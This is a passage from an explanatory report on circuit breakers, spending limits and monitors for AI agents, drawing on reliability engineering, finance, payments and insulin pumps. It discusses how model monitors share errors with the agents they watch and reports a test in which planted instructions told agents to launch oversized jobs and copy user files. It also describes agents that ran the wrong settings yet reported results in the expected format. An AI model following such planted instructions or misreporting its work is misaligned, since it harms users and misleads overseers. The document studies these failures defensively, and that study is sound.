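A third check of the same kind adds little, because a cause that makes the first two fail together also makes the third fail. Removing half of these shared causes helps more, as does making each check twice as accurate.

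An operator rarely knows β in advance but can estimate it by planting faults and counting how many get past both checks. Of 1,000 planted faults, two or three would get past both checks if the checks were independent, and about 12 would if they shared a fifth of their misses. The planted faults need to resemble real ones and include errors in the data that both checks use.

Studies of language models usually report a correlation between errors instead of β. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact conversion:

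joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ is 0 when the two checks' errors are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same cases. If each check misses 5 percent of cases, the formula gives the share that both miss as 0.25 percent plus 4.75 percent times ρ. A correlation of 0.19 is enough to produce the 1.2 percent.

### Programs written independently

Engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million random cases.

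Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result in more than 99.9 percent of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight did. Independent errors would have produced about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had tested. They also cautioned that one small program isn't enough to draw conclusions about all software, and that voting may still help, though less than it would if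 errors were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry test came from five agent systems, many models and three programming languages. They failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the agent system often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

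Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two members of a group shared it, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

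A monitor built on another company's model may still make the same errors as the agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models also shared errors across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that mistakes grow more similar as models improve, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after allowing for accuracy. A monitor similar to the agent may therefore be too lenient.

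Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For k = 9 judges, the effective number of independent judges is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looks. The items were hard, and the best single judge scored only 71.8 percent, compared with 72.0 percent for the panel.

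Other kinds of task give similar results:

- **Legal questions.** *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5.
- **Forecasts.** In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
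- **Mathematics.** Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2 percent, though the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. The finding rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise figures understate how often a whole panel fails.

To measure how much a different model family helps, Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims. The correlation between the models' written answers was 0.25. Two checks that each miss 5 percent would have a joint miss rate of 1.4 percent at that correlation and 2.1 percent at Kohli's 0.39. These conversions are rough because nobody measured the correlations on agents' actions.

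They also read the models' internal activations with simple classifiers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so an operator learns more by testing the specific pair than by checking who made the models. A more accurate monitor can be the better choice even if its errors are more correlated with the agent's.

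An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by giving each model a statement and its opposite in separate queries, such as "this refund is within the limit" and "this refund is over the limit". One statement must be false, so if both models accept both, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, this method found between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers. It misses every case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so its count of shared errors is a minimum.

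### Fixed rules and language models as monitors

A deterministic check applies a written rule and always gives the same answer to the same input. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) gives two reasons for preferring such checks to a second model. An auditor can work out afterwards why the check allowed each action, and an attacker can't persuade the check to approve a harmful action, even after getting the agent to attempt it.

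Such a check detects only violations of rules that somebody has written. It can confirm that a refund is under $200 and goes to the original card, but not that the customer's photo shows the damage described. A language model can compare the photo with the complaint and may also detect a problem nobody foresaw, but its decisions are less predictable and it misses some of the same problems as the agent.

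Rules can be wrong too, as Maat's false alarms showed. An early version of Metere's software misread a request for 64 processes as a request for two, which would have let the job through under any limit from two to 63. Engineers can find a bug like this with a test and fix it for good, whereas correcting one of a model's mistakes gives less assurance that it will handle similar cases correctly.

Rule-based and model-based checks work best together when the model can hold an action that the rules allow but can't release one that the rules block. An attacker who misleads the model then gains nothing beyond what the rules already permit. An external gate like SoundGate is a good place to enforce this. Rules and models probably have fewer misses in common than two models do, but none of the studies above measured this.

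### The separate safety systems of industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries have long used separate systems for control and protection. A control system continuously adjusts valves to keep a reactor near, say, 10 bar. A second system, called a safety instrumented system, does nothing unless the pressure reaches 15 bar, when it cuts off the feed. It has its own pressure sensor, controller and valve, and the control system can't change its threshold. Its valve typically needs power to stay open, so a power cut or a broken wire also shuts off the feed. The international standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for these systems.

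A sensor fault can cause a costly shutdown, so plants often install three sensors and act when two agree. The table shows why, using checks that each miss 5 percent of dangerous events and wrongly flag 1 percent of normal ones.

| Rule for halting | Misses, independent errors | False halts, independent errors | Misses, a fifth with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check objects | 5% | 1% | 5% |
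| Either of two objects | 0.25% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Both of two object | 9.8% | 0.01% | 8.8% |
| Two of three object | 0.7% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

A two-out-of-three rule, which halts the system when at least two of three monitors trip, gives few misses and very few false halts if the monitors' errors are independent. A shared cause of error doubles the rule's miss rate, so engineers may combine sensors of different types or from different makers.

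A safety system that sits idle for years can fail without anyone noticing. On 11 December 2005, at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, the gauge on a tank stuck while petrol was flowing in. An independent switch should have stopped the flow at a higher level, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that kept its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people.

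Regular tests limit how long a failed monitor goes unnoticed. If a monitor fails once every two years on average and staff repair it only when a test reveals the fault, it is out of service about 21 percent of the time with yearly tests and 2 percent with monthly ones. An agent's monitor is much cheaper to test than a valve, so an operator can test it daily.

A refund agent could have a similar system. The sensor would be the bank's own record of money leaving the account, and the controller would be a short program that adds up the last hour's payments. In place of the valve, the payment service would reject the agent's credentials once the total passed $10,000. The agent would have no access to any of the three. The design suits refunds because they have a safe state, in which customers wait for their money.

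### A runtime for agents on supercomputers

Metere describes a system with a similar separation, from the company Enclawed. It supervises agents that start simulations on supercomputers, where a single command can use thousands of hours of computing time. It has three parts:

1. **A gate before each launch.** The gate reads the agent's command and compares it with the site's policy on programs, job sizes and total computing time. It refuses any launch command it can't fully interpret.
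2. **Short leases.** A running job may continue only while it holds a lease, which lasted about ten seconds in the tests. A group of coordinating programs renews the lease when it receives a signed message that the machine is in order. The signing key is in a separate hardware device, so somebody who takes over the machine can't copy it.
3. **A supervisor for each process.** The supervisor pauses the process if its lease runs out and kills it if the hardware device reports tampering.

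Under the lease, the job stops unless the coordinators keep renewing its permission, which is the reverse of how a kill switch usually works. When Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, all 16 agents paused within eight seconds. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

In the main tests, 16 agents based on a small model, Gemma 4, each had to run a physics simulation. Four of them received planted instructions to start an oversized job and to copy the user's home directory to an archive. Over five runs, the gate denied all 24 planted launches the agents attempted and allowed all 108 other launches. Supervision added about three seconds to the start of each job, which is less than 0.1 percent of the length of an hour-long job.

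The 24 denials are limited evidence because they covered only two kinds of forbidden job, and a fixed rule refuses the same command every time. The 108 permitted launches all used the same program on a single process. A site with varied work should expect some false refusals. The gate can record its decisions without enforcing them, so staff can count the false refusals before they turn enforcement on.

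The tests ran on one computer, so they provide little evidence of how well the coordinators would survive faults on separate machines. In another test, all 16 processes of a job relied on one hardware device, and removing it killed them all. This is a common-cause failure, though it is a safe way for a simulation to fail.

The gate also can't check whether a permitted job is the right one. In the best of three runs, only 5 of the 16 agents reported a correct result. In another, 12 ran the simulation with its default settings instead of the ones they were given. Every wrong report had the expected format. Metere found the errors by recomputing each result from the simulation's log, which amounts to a second monitor with a different input. Metere advises sites to do the same, and to run the jobs under an account that the agent can't use.

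### Who answers the alert

A monitor that cannot halt agents depends on whoever receives its alerts to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an evaluation, weeks before the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

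Every alert needs a deadline for a decision and an owner with the authority to halt the agent. If nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, the agent should pause automatically, provided it has a safe state. Nobody was responsible for acting on Knight Capital's 97 e-mails. But an owner can make the wrong decision, particularly after many false alarms, so the operator should write down beforehand which alerts require a pause and who may approve carrying on. The approver's own deadline should not depend on the agent.

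The rule should weigh the cost of a pause against the possible harm. Suppose an alert has a 1 percent chance of being real, a pause costs $2,000 and an intrusion would cost $1 million. Ignoring the alert then costs $10,000 on average, so the owner should pause the agent even though the alert is almost certainly false.

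## Halts and limits in financial markets and payments

Stock exchanges have halted trading automatically for almost four decades, so finance has the longest public record of what circuit breakers do. Halting a refund agent only makes customers wait for their money, but an investor who can't sell during a trading halt still loses money if prices fall, and a payment that stops halfway can leave one side unpaid.

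### The layers and their thresholds

Orders to buy or sell US shares are subject to three controls. The broker checks each order, a price band limits the prices at which a stock can trade, and a market-wide halt can stop trading in all stocks.

| Layer | What trips it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | An order above the broker's own limits | The broker rejects the order |
| Single-stock band, large companies | Quotes stuck for 15 seconds at a price 5% from the recent average | Five-minute pause in that stock |
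| Single-stock band, most other stocks | The same, at 10% | Five-minute pause in that stock |
| Market-wide halt, Level 1 | S&P 500 index 7% below the previous close | 15-minute pause, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| Market-wide halt, Level 2 | 13% below | The same |
| Market-wide halt, Level 3 | 20% below | Trading ends for the day |

The single-stock bands follow the average price of the past five minutes. If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they cannot trade below $95 or above $105. When the lowest offer sits at $95 for 15 seconds with no buyer, the exchange pauses the stock and reopens it with an auction. Because the average moves with the price, the bands stop sudden jumps but not steady declines. A stock falling 1 percent a minute would stay inside the band and lose 45 percent in an hour. A steady decline can still trigger the market-wide halt, which measures from the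 previous day's close.

Bands can also be wrong. On 3 June 2024, the service that publishes them sent out incorrect ones, probably because of a new software release. Trading paused in about 40 stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway's main shares appeared to fall from over $620,000 to $185. The operators recovered by switching to a second data centre that still ran the old version, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken Berkshire trades.

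The broker's checks come from the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and Knight Capital broke two years later. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. The rule requires each broker to block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit, that look like duplicates, or that have an unreasonable price or size. With narrow exceptions, the broker alone must control these checks, so a customer's trading agent can't raise its own limit. The rule doesn't set dollar amounts, so each broker chooses its own, and a limit that is far too high may appear to comply while stopping very few orders.

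The European Union's equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, is more specific about design. It applies to firms that trade by algorithm and covers most of the controls that an AI agent needs:

- **Caps before each order.** Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange.
- **A breaker with a manual reset.** After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch a strategy off until a designated employee turns it back on.
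- **Controlled deployment.** Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must limit how many instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and how many venues it uses.
- **Monitoring.** Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Both the trader and an independent risk function must watch the trading.
- **A kill function.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue.

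RTS 6 also lets firms set most of the numbers themselves, apart from a few such as the five-second requirement. It requires firms to test their systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, which is sensible given that Knight's risk screen lagged when volumes rose.

The kill function cancels orders but can't undo trades, so it may leave a firm with an unhedged position. Suppose an agent has bought $10 million of shares and placed an order to sell index futures as a hedge against a general market fall. If someone uses the kill function before the futures order executes, the firm keeps the shares without the hedge, and a 3 percent drop in their price costs it $300,000. A trading firm is safe when its position is small or hedged, and cancelling every order may move it further from that state. Whoever uses the kill function therefore needs authority to trade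 out of the remaining positions.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading company had hard limits, which reject an order, and soft limits, which display a warning that a person can dismiss. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority described what happened with these limits in notices published in May 2024.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. They typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion.

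1. Hard limits blocked $255 billion of the basket.
2. The system displayed a pop-up with 711 warning messages, of which the trader could see 18 lines without scrolling. The trader dismissed it without having to read the rest.
3. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in small portions through the day.
4. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares on several European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, about 15 minutes later.

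The hard limits blocked parts of the basket, but the rest was still more than 3,000 times the size of the intended sale. Citigroup had no hard limit that could reject the whole basket. A refund agent with a cap on each refund but none on the total has the same gap, so it can pay out any amount overall. A limit of $500 million per basket would have allowed a sale eight times as large as the intended one and still blocked this entire basket.

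The algorithm's slow pace did the most to limit the damage. It sold roughly $100 million a minute, so 99 percent of what it had received was unsold when the trader cancelled. Citigroup had slowed the algorithm to get better prices, but this also happened to cap the rate of selling. Even so, the main Swedish share index briefly fell by about 8 percent. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and the two British regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The FCA found that staff who monitored trading took too long to escalate the alerts.

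A soft limit assumes that a person will read the warning and reconsider, which even people are unlikely to do when the warning has 711 lines. An agent could dismiss it in milliseconds, perhaps because its instructions say to complete the sale. For an agent, a soft limit should hold the order until somebody outside the trade approves it. RTS 6 already has a similar requirement for when a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, for that trade only and in exceptional circumstances.

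Hard limits can also block legitimate orders. When an index changes its members, a desk may need to sell several hundred million dollars of shares before the close, and a rejected order could leave it holding them overnight. Citigroup's error was so large that almost any limit would have caught it without blocking such trades. An order for ten times the intended amount would have been much harder to distinguish from a legitimate order on a busy day.

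### Whether halts calm markets

Defenders of market-wide halts say a pause can bring buyers back during a crash. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that buyers stay away when prices move so fast that they can't know what price they will get. A pause lets the exchange publish how many shares are for sale, so buyers can come in at a known price. It also gives traders time to find cash for the extra collateral that lenders and clearing houses demand after a fall.

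The main objection to circuit breakers is that people who expect a halt will try to sell before it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam made this argument in 1994, and economists now call the result the magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing built a fuller model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, in which optimists borrow to buy more shares. They can't adjust those holdings while the market is closed, so they must cut their borrowing before a halt. As the price nears the threshold, it has to drop far enough for pessimists to hold the shares instead. In the model, the breaker narrows the day's range of prices but makes them more volatile and a fall to the threshold more likely.

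China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. That day the index reached the first threshold shortly after 1:10 p.m. and, once trading resumed, took about six minutes to reach the second. On 7 January it reached the first threshold at 9:42 a.m., trading resumed at 9:57, and the market closed for the day about two minutes later. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. Its spokesman said the breaker had not been the main cause of the fall but had shown a magnet effect, and that its harm outweighed its benefit.

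Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the thresholds were also too close together. A simple random-walk calculation shows how much this matters, even if nobody rushes to sell. Suppose an index has just resumed trading after its first halt on a crisis day, with a full day's trading ahead and a standard deviation of 4 percent a day. It has a 62 percent chance of falling another 2 points, which would have closed China's market, but only a 13 percent chance of falling another 6 points, the distance between the first two US levels. Chinese investors who needed to sell that day therefore had good reason to do so soon after a pause, before the market could close.

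The US had a similar experience with its older thresholds, which it set in points of the Dow Jones index. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for half an hour. The Dow fell another 200 points within 25 minutes of trading resuming, which closed the market early. Traders told SEC staff that some had hurried to sell before the second halt. The Dow rose 337 points the next day, and the exchanges replaced the point thresholds with much wider percentage ones in 1998. They adopted today's levels in 2013.

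**The United States, March 2020.** The Level 1 halt tripped four times as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached Level 2. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and that it found no magnet effect. Its members had a stake in the findings, since the exchanges run the halts. The four halts are also a weak test for a magnet effect. On the first three days, the halt came within minutes of the opening, after index futures had already fallen to their overnight limit, so there was little time for a rush towards the threshold. The index drifted down to the threshold during the day only on 18 March. It closed below the halt level on three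 of the four days, though nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the halts.

Money market funds give clearer evidence that people rush to withdraw before a threshold is reached. These funds hold short-term debt, and investors treat them much like bank deposits. Under a US rule that took effect in 2016, some funds could charge a fee or block withdrawals once assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30 percent of the total. Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to this threshold. This comparison is persuasive because every fund faced the same pandemic. In 2023 the SEC abolished the power to block withdrawals on this basis.

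Short pauses seem to do better. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling 75,000 index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate set to 9 percent of recent trading volume regardless of price. Other automated traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's circuit breaker paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Futures prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not cover them. Regulators introduced the single-stock controls after this crash.

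Price limits on individual stocks show a similar contrast. In Taiwan, where stocks could not trade beyond a daily price limit, David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with weak evidence of the same at the lower one. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such effect in Spain, where a stock that reached its limit went into a five-minute auction, so traders lost little by waiting.

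A pause may still not calm traders. In a 2019 study, Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared paused Nasdaq stocks with similar stocks that kept trading. Pauses broke runs of rising or falling prices and helped the market find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. Overall, the evidence supports short pauses, widely spaced thresholds and an auction at the end of each pause, more to prevent absurd prices and interrupt faulty programs than to calm panic.

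### Whether the same halts would work on AI agents

A 15-minute pause gives a fund manager time to phone colleagues and look at the news. Agents need far less time, and if many of them use the same model and read the same news, they may reach the same decision during the pause. They can also continuously calculate how far the market is from a threshold, so a magnet effect could build faster than it does among people. Nobody has tested this in a real market.

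The Bank of England has been discussing such questions with an advisory group from banks, technology companies and universities. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members said that agents may make decisions too quickly for the usual escalation to a person who can use a kill switch. Some warned that using a kill switch to shut off a faulty system might also impede payments across the financial system. Others wondered whether AI posed any new risk compared with older trading algorithms, though members noted that AI is less predictable and operates at a larger scale. Members thought that firms might need predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses.

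In *Agents of change*, a speech given at the end of June, Breeden (2026) asked whether markets need new safeguards against malfunctioning AI, such as a kill switch that could restrict or halt all trading in a crash. She listed this as a research topic, alongside giving agents objectives that take account of public policy. The Bank's simulated markets are meant to help answer the question about safeguards. She also said that a person can't realistically approve everything agents do. Seers, reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had long insisted that existing rules were enough.

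A switch that stops only AI trading would have to identify which orders come from AI. RTS 6 requires firms to know which algorithm placed each order, but the label on an algorithm doesn't show which company's model it uses. If a widely used model were faulty, the authorities would have to stop every algorithm unless they had a register linking algorithms to models.

Stopping the agents also removes buyers. Suppose that in a falling market investors want to sell 1,000 shares and buy 800, leaving 200 unsold. If agents placed 600 of the sell orders and 400 of the buy orders, switching them off leaves 400 of each, and the market balances. If they placed 400 of the sell orders and 480 of the buy orders, switching them off leaves 600 to sell and 320 to buy, and the unsold shares rise to 280. The authorities would have only minutes to work out which case they faced. Danielsson (2025) argues more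 generally in *AI and financial stability* that AI systems can't simply be turned off when others depend on them, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption.

A market-wide halt stops everyone, which avoids the problem of sorting orders. It works best where trading happens on a few exchanges that follow the same rules. Adrian (2026) warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where AI could speed up trading. Many bonds, for example, trade directly between dealers, with no exchange to halt trading. Protection in those markets would depend mostly on each firm's own caps.

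The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record two practical aims from the advisory group's June meeting: to keep agents' actions within clearly defined limits, and to ask whether the whole system, as well as each firm, can observe and contain them. A separate workshop proposed a sequence for when an AI system stops behaving as expected. The firm identifies the type of failure, looks for the signals that reveal it, gathers the minimum evidence for a diagnosis and applies controls it chose beforehand. With a fast trading agent, the firm may have to apply the controls first and diagnose the failure after the halt.

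Officials have repeated the warnings since then without setting thresholds. In late September, Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wanted a kill switch before new rules arrive. In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten market liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. In its latest assessment, the committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions still limited but wants safeguards to grow with agents' authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The article also reports an October survey of British financial firms, in which 46 percent of those that answered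 in full had agents that act within defined restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

The United States has so far relied on its existing rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warns in its 2026 guidance, *GenAI*, that agents may exceed the authority their user intended and that their decisions may be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to limit agents' actions, track them and involve a person. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reports that member firms are beginning to explore agents that devise and execute trading strategies, and states that its observations create no new requirements. The Market Access Rule applies regardless of who or what chose the trade, so a broker must check an agent's order as it would any other. These checks work quite well against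 an order of the wrong size, but they don't stop a thousand agents from each sending a reasonable sell order at the same moment.

### Agents and bank runs

Agents that manage people's savings could create a similar problem for banks. On 9 March 2023, customers acting without AI agents withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond.

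Banks could face large, sudden withdrawals without a panic. *The Mills Review*, which Sheldon Mills wrote for the FCA (Mills, 2026), puts the money in low-interest British savings accounts at £300 billion. If agents looking for better rates moved a tenth of that on the same day, banks would have to find £30 billion, even though every agent had done what its customer wanted. Mills writes that widespread delegation to agents could in theory lead to money moving continuously between products.

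A bank could limit how fast agents withdraw money, but the money market funds show the danger of a visible threshold. If agents know that a bank will block transfers once a fifth of its deposits have left, each has a reason to withdraw before then. A small delay that applies every day gives them no such reason, because there is no threshold to beat. For example, a bank could delay all large agent transfers by two hours, which in ordinary times would cost a customer moving £50,000 about 46 pence in interest at 4 percent a year. But a house buyer may need the money at once, so the bank would have to let customers confirm urgent transfers in person or in its app.

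### Spending mandates

Payment rules are written for people who approve each payment, as Mills points out, but an AI agent may pay days or weeks after the customer gave it instructions. A spending mandate replaces approval of each payment with a written grant of authority that a bank or shop can check. Mills recommends that mandates state their scope, their limits and how the customer can revoke them.

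Suppose a customer lets an agent buy groceries from two named supermarkets, for up to £80 an order and £320 a month, until 31 December. Each time the agent tries to pay, the customer's bank would:

1. confirm that the customer signed the mandate and that this agent is the one it names;
2. check that the mandate is still in force;
3. compare the shop and the amount with the limits;
4. add the amount to the month's total, and refuse the payment if the total would pass £320.

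If a fault makes the agent repeat an £80 order every ten minutes, the fifth order fails, so the customer loses at most £320 that month. The mandate doesn't check whether the agent bought the right things. It also can't protect a customer who sets a limit of £5,000 to avoid interruptions.

Some payment systems already support spending limits. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates that can include a price limit and an expiry date. British banks offer variable recurring payments, in which a customer agrees once to a maximum per payment and per period. But these limits cap an agent's total spending only if somebody adds up its payments across platforms. If four payment platforms each enforce a £320 limit separately, the agent can spend £1,280. Mills finds that the standards now in development don't work with one another and that revoking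 an agent's authority depends on the platform. The customer's bank is the natural place to keep the total, because money leaves the account there whichever platform the agent uses.

How quickly a cancellation takes effect depends on how often somebody checks the mandate. If the bank looks it up at every payment, cancelling it stops the next payment. If the shop relies on a digital pass that stays valid for an hour, the agent can keep spending for up to an hour after the customer cancels, and that delay is part of t_halt. A shorter-lived pass requires more checks and fails more often when the bank's system is slow, so an hour may be acceptable for groceries and a minute more suitable for transfers between accounts.

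Nobody has settled who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A British bank must generally refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and this rule seems to cover payments by an agent that exceeds its mandate. The harder case is an agent that stays within its mandate but buys the wrong thing or is misled by a dishonest shop. Breeden counts consent for multiple transactions and liability for mistaken ones among regulators' biggest problems, and the British Treasury plans to consult on payments by agents. In the meantime, Mills expects a firm that can't tell who would bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm every step, which is fairly safe but removes most of the reason for having an agent. According to Business Quarter, some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts.

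### What a halt does to payments in flight

A payment passes through several stages, and a halt has a different effect at each.

| Stage when the halt arrives | Position | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | No money has moved | Hold it and show staff when it is due |
| Sent, with no reply | The bank may or may not have accepted it | Ask the bank, using the original reference, before sending anything again |
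| Card payment approved but not collected | The shop can still collect money that the bank has reserved | Tell the shop to collect it or release it |
| Instant transfer accepted | The payer can't withdraw it | Record it and, if it was wrong, ask the recipient to return it |
| One of two linked payments made | One side has paid and the other hasn't | Complete the second payment, unless that one is faulty |

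The last row has a famous precedent. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt at the end of the German business day. Other banks had already paid it German marks and never received the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. Bankers still call this Herstatt risk, and large currency trades now often go through a service, CLS, that releases each payment only if the other is ready. An agent that exchanges currencies should use such a service where it can, so that a halt can't block one payment after the other has gone through.

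Halting only one side of a transaction flow can also be expensive. In November 1985, a software fault prevented the Bank of New York from sending out government bonds that it had bought for resale. Bonds kept arriving, and its account at the Federal Reserve paid for each one automatically. By the end of the day the bank needed an overnight loan of about $23 billion, which cost it roughly $5 million in interest. A kill switch that stops an agent's deliveries but not its purchases would cause the same problem. The halt should cover both, or a person should take over the deliveries.

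For a company that pays its own bills, a halt is usually cheap. If its agent pays 500 invoices a day, each for £4,000, a one-day halt delays £2 million. At 12 percent annual interest for late payment, that costs about £660, much less than a single invoice paid to the wrong account. A halt can do more harm when it delays payroll, because employees may miss their rent, or a house purchase, because the seller often needs the money to complete another purchase the same day. On 20 October 2014, the Bank of England's settlement system failed for about nine hours and delayed house sales across the country. The Bank kept the system open into the evening and completed that day's payments, so the failure caused delay and distress, but no money went missing.

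A bank that processes payments for others is the least able to stop, because other banks count on its payments to fund their own. If a bank normally receives £1 billion an hour and pays out the same amount, a three-hour halt in its outgoing payments traps £3 billion that other banks expected to use, and some of them may then delay their own payments. Members of the Bank's advisory group feared this kind of disruption from a kill switch.

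The bank can reduce the risk by separating the agent from the payment service. If the agent only decides which payments to make, and ordinary software sends them, staff can switch off the agent while the software completes the payments already approved. For new payments, the bank can use fixed rules, such as paying known recipients up to their usual amount and sending the rest to staff for review. The bank needs to rehearse this with real volumes. If the agent handles 20,000 payments a day and the rules cover 95 percent of them, staff must review the other 1,000. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, so seven or eight people must be available on the day somebody switches off the agent.

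## Halts and limits in healthcare

Halting a medical treatment may make the patient worse, whereas a company that halts its payments usually loses some interest. Someone with type 1 diabetes makes almost no insulin, and the fast-acting insulin in a pump wears off within a few hours. If the pump stops and nobody notices, acids build up in the blood and the person may need emergency care the same day. Too much insulin can cause harm even sooner, by lowering blood sugar enough to cause a seizure. An automatic pump therefore has no fully safe state, and its designers must decide what it should do after a halt.

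### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a control program that adjusts the background flow of insulin every five minutes. Developers often test these programs in the UVA/Padova simulator first. The programs are far simpler than AI agents, but they also act without a person approving each dose.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first of these systems on the market. It capped the flow at a maximum calculated for each user, and it could leave automatic mode for several reasons:

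- Glucose had stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour, or above 250 for three hours. The target was 120.
- The pump had delivered its maximum for four hours, or its minimum for two and a half.
- The sensor had stopped sending readings, or the user had not checked it against a finger-prick test.

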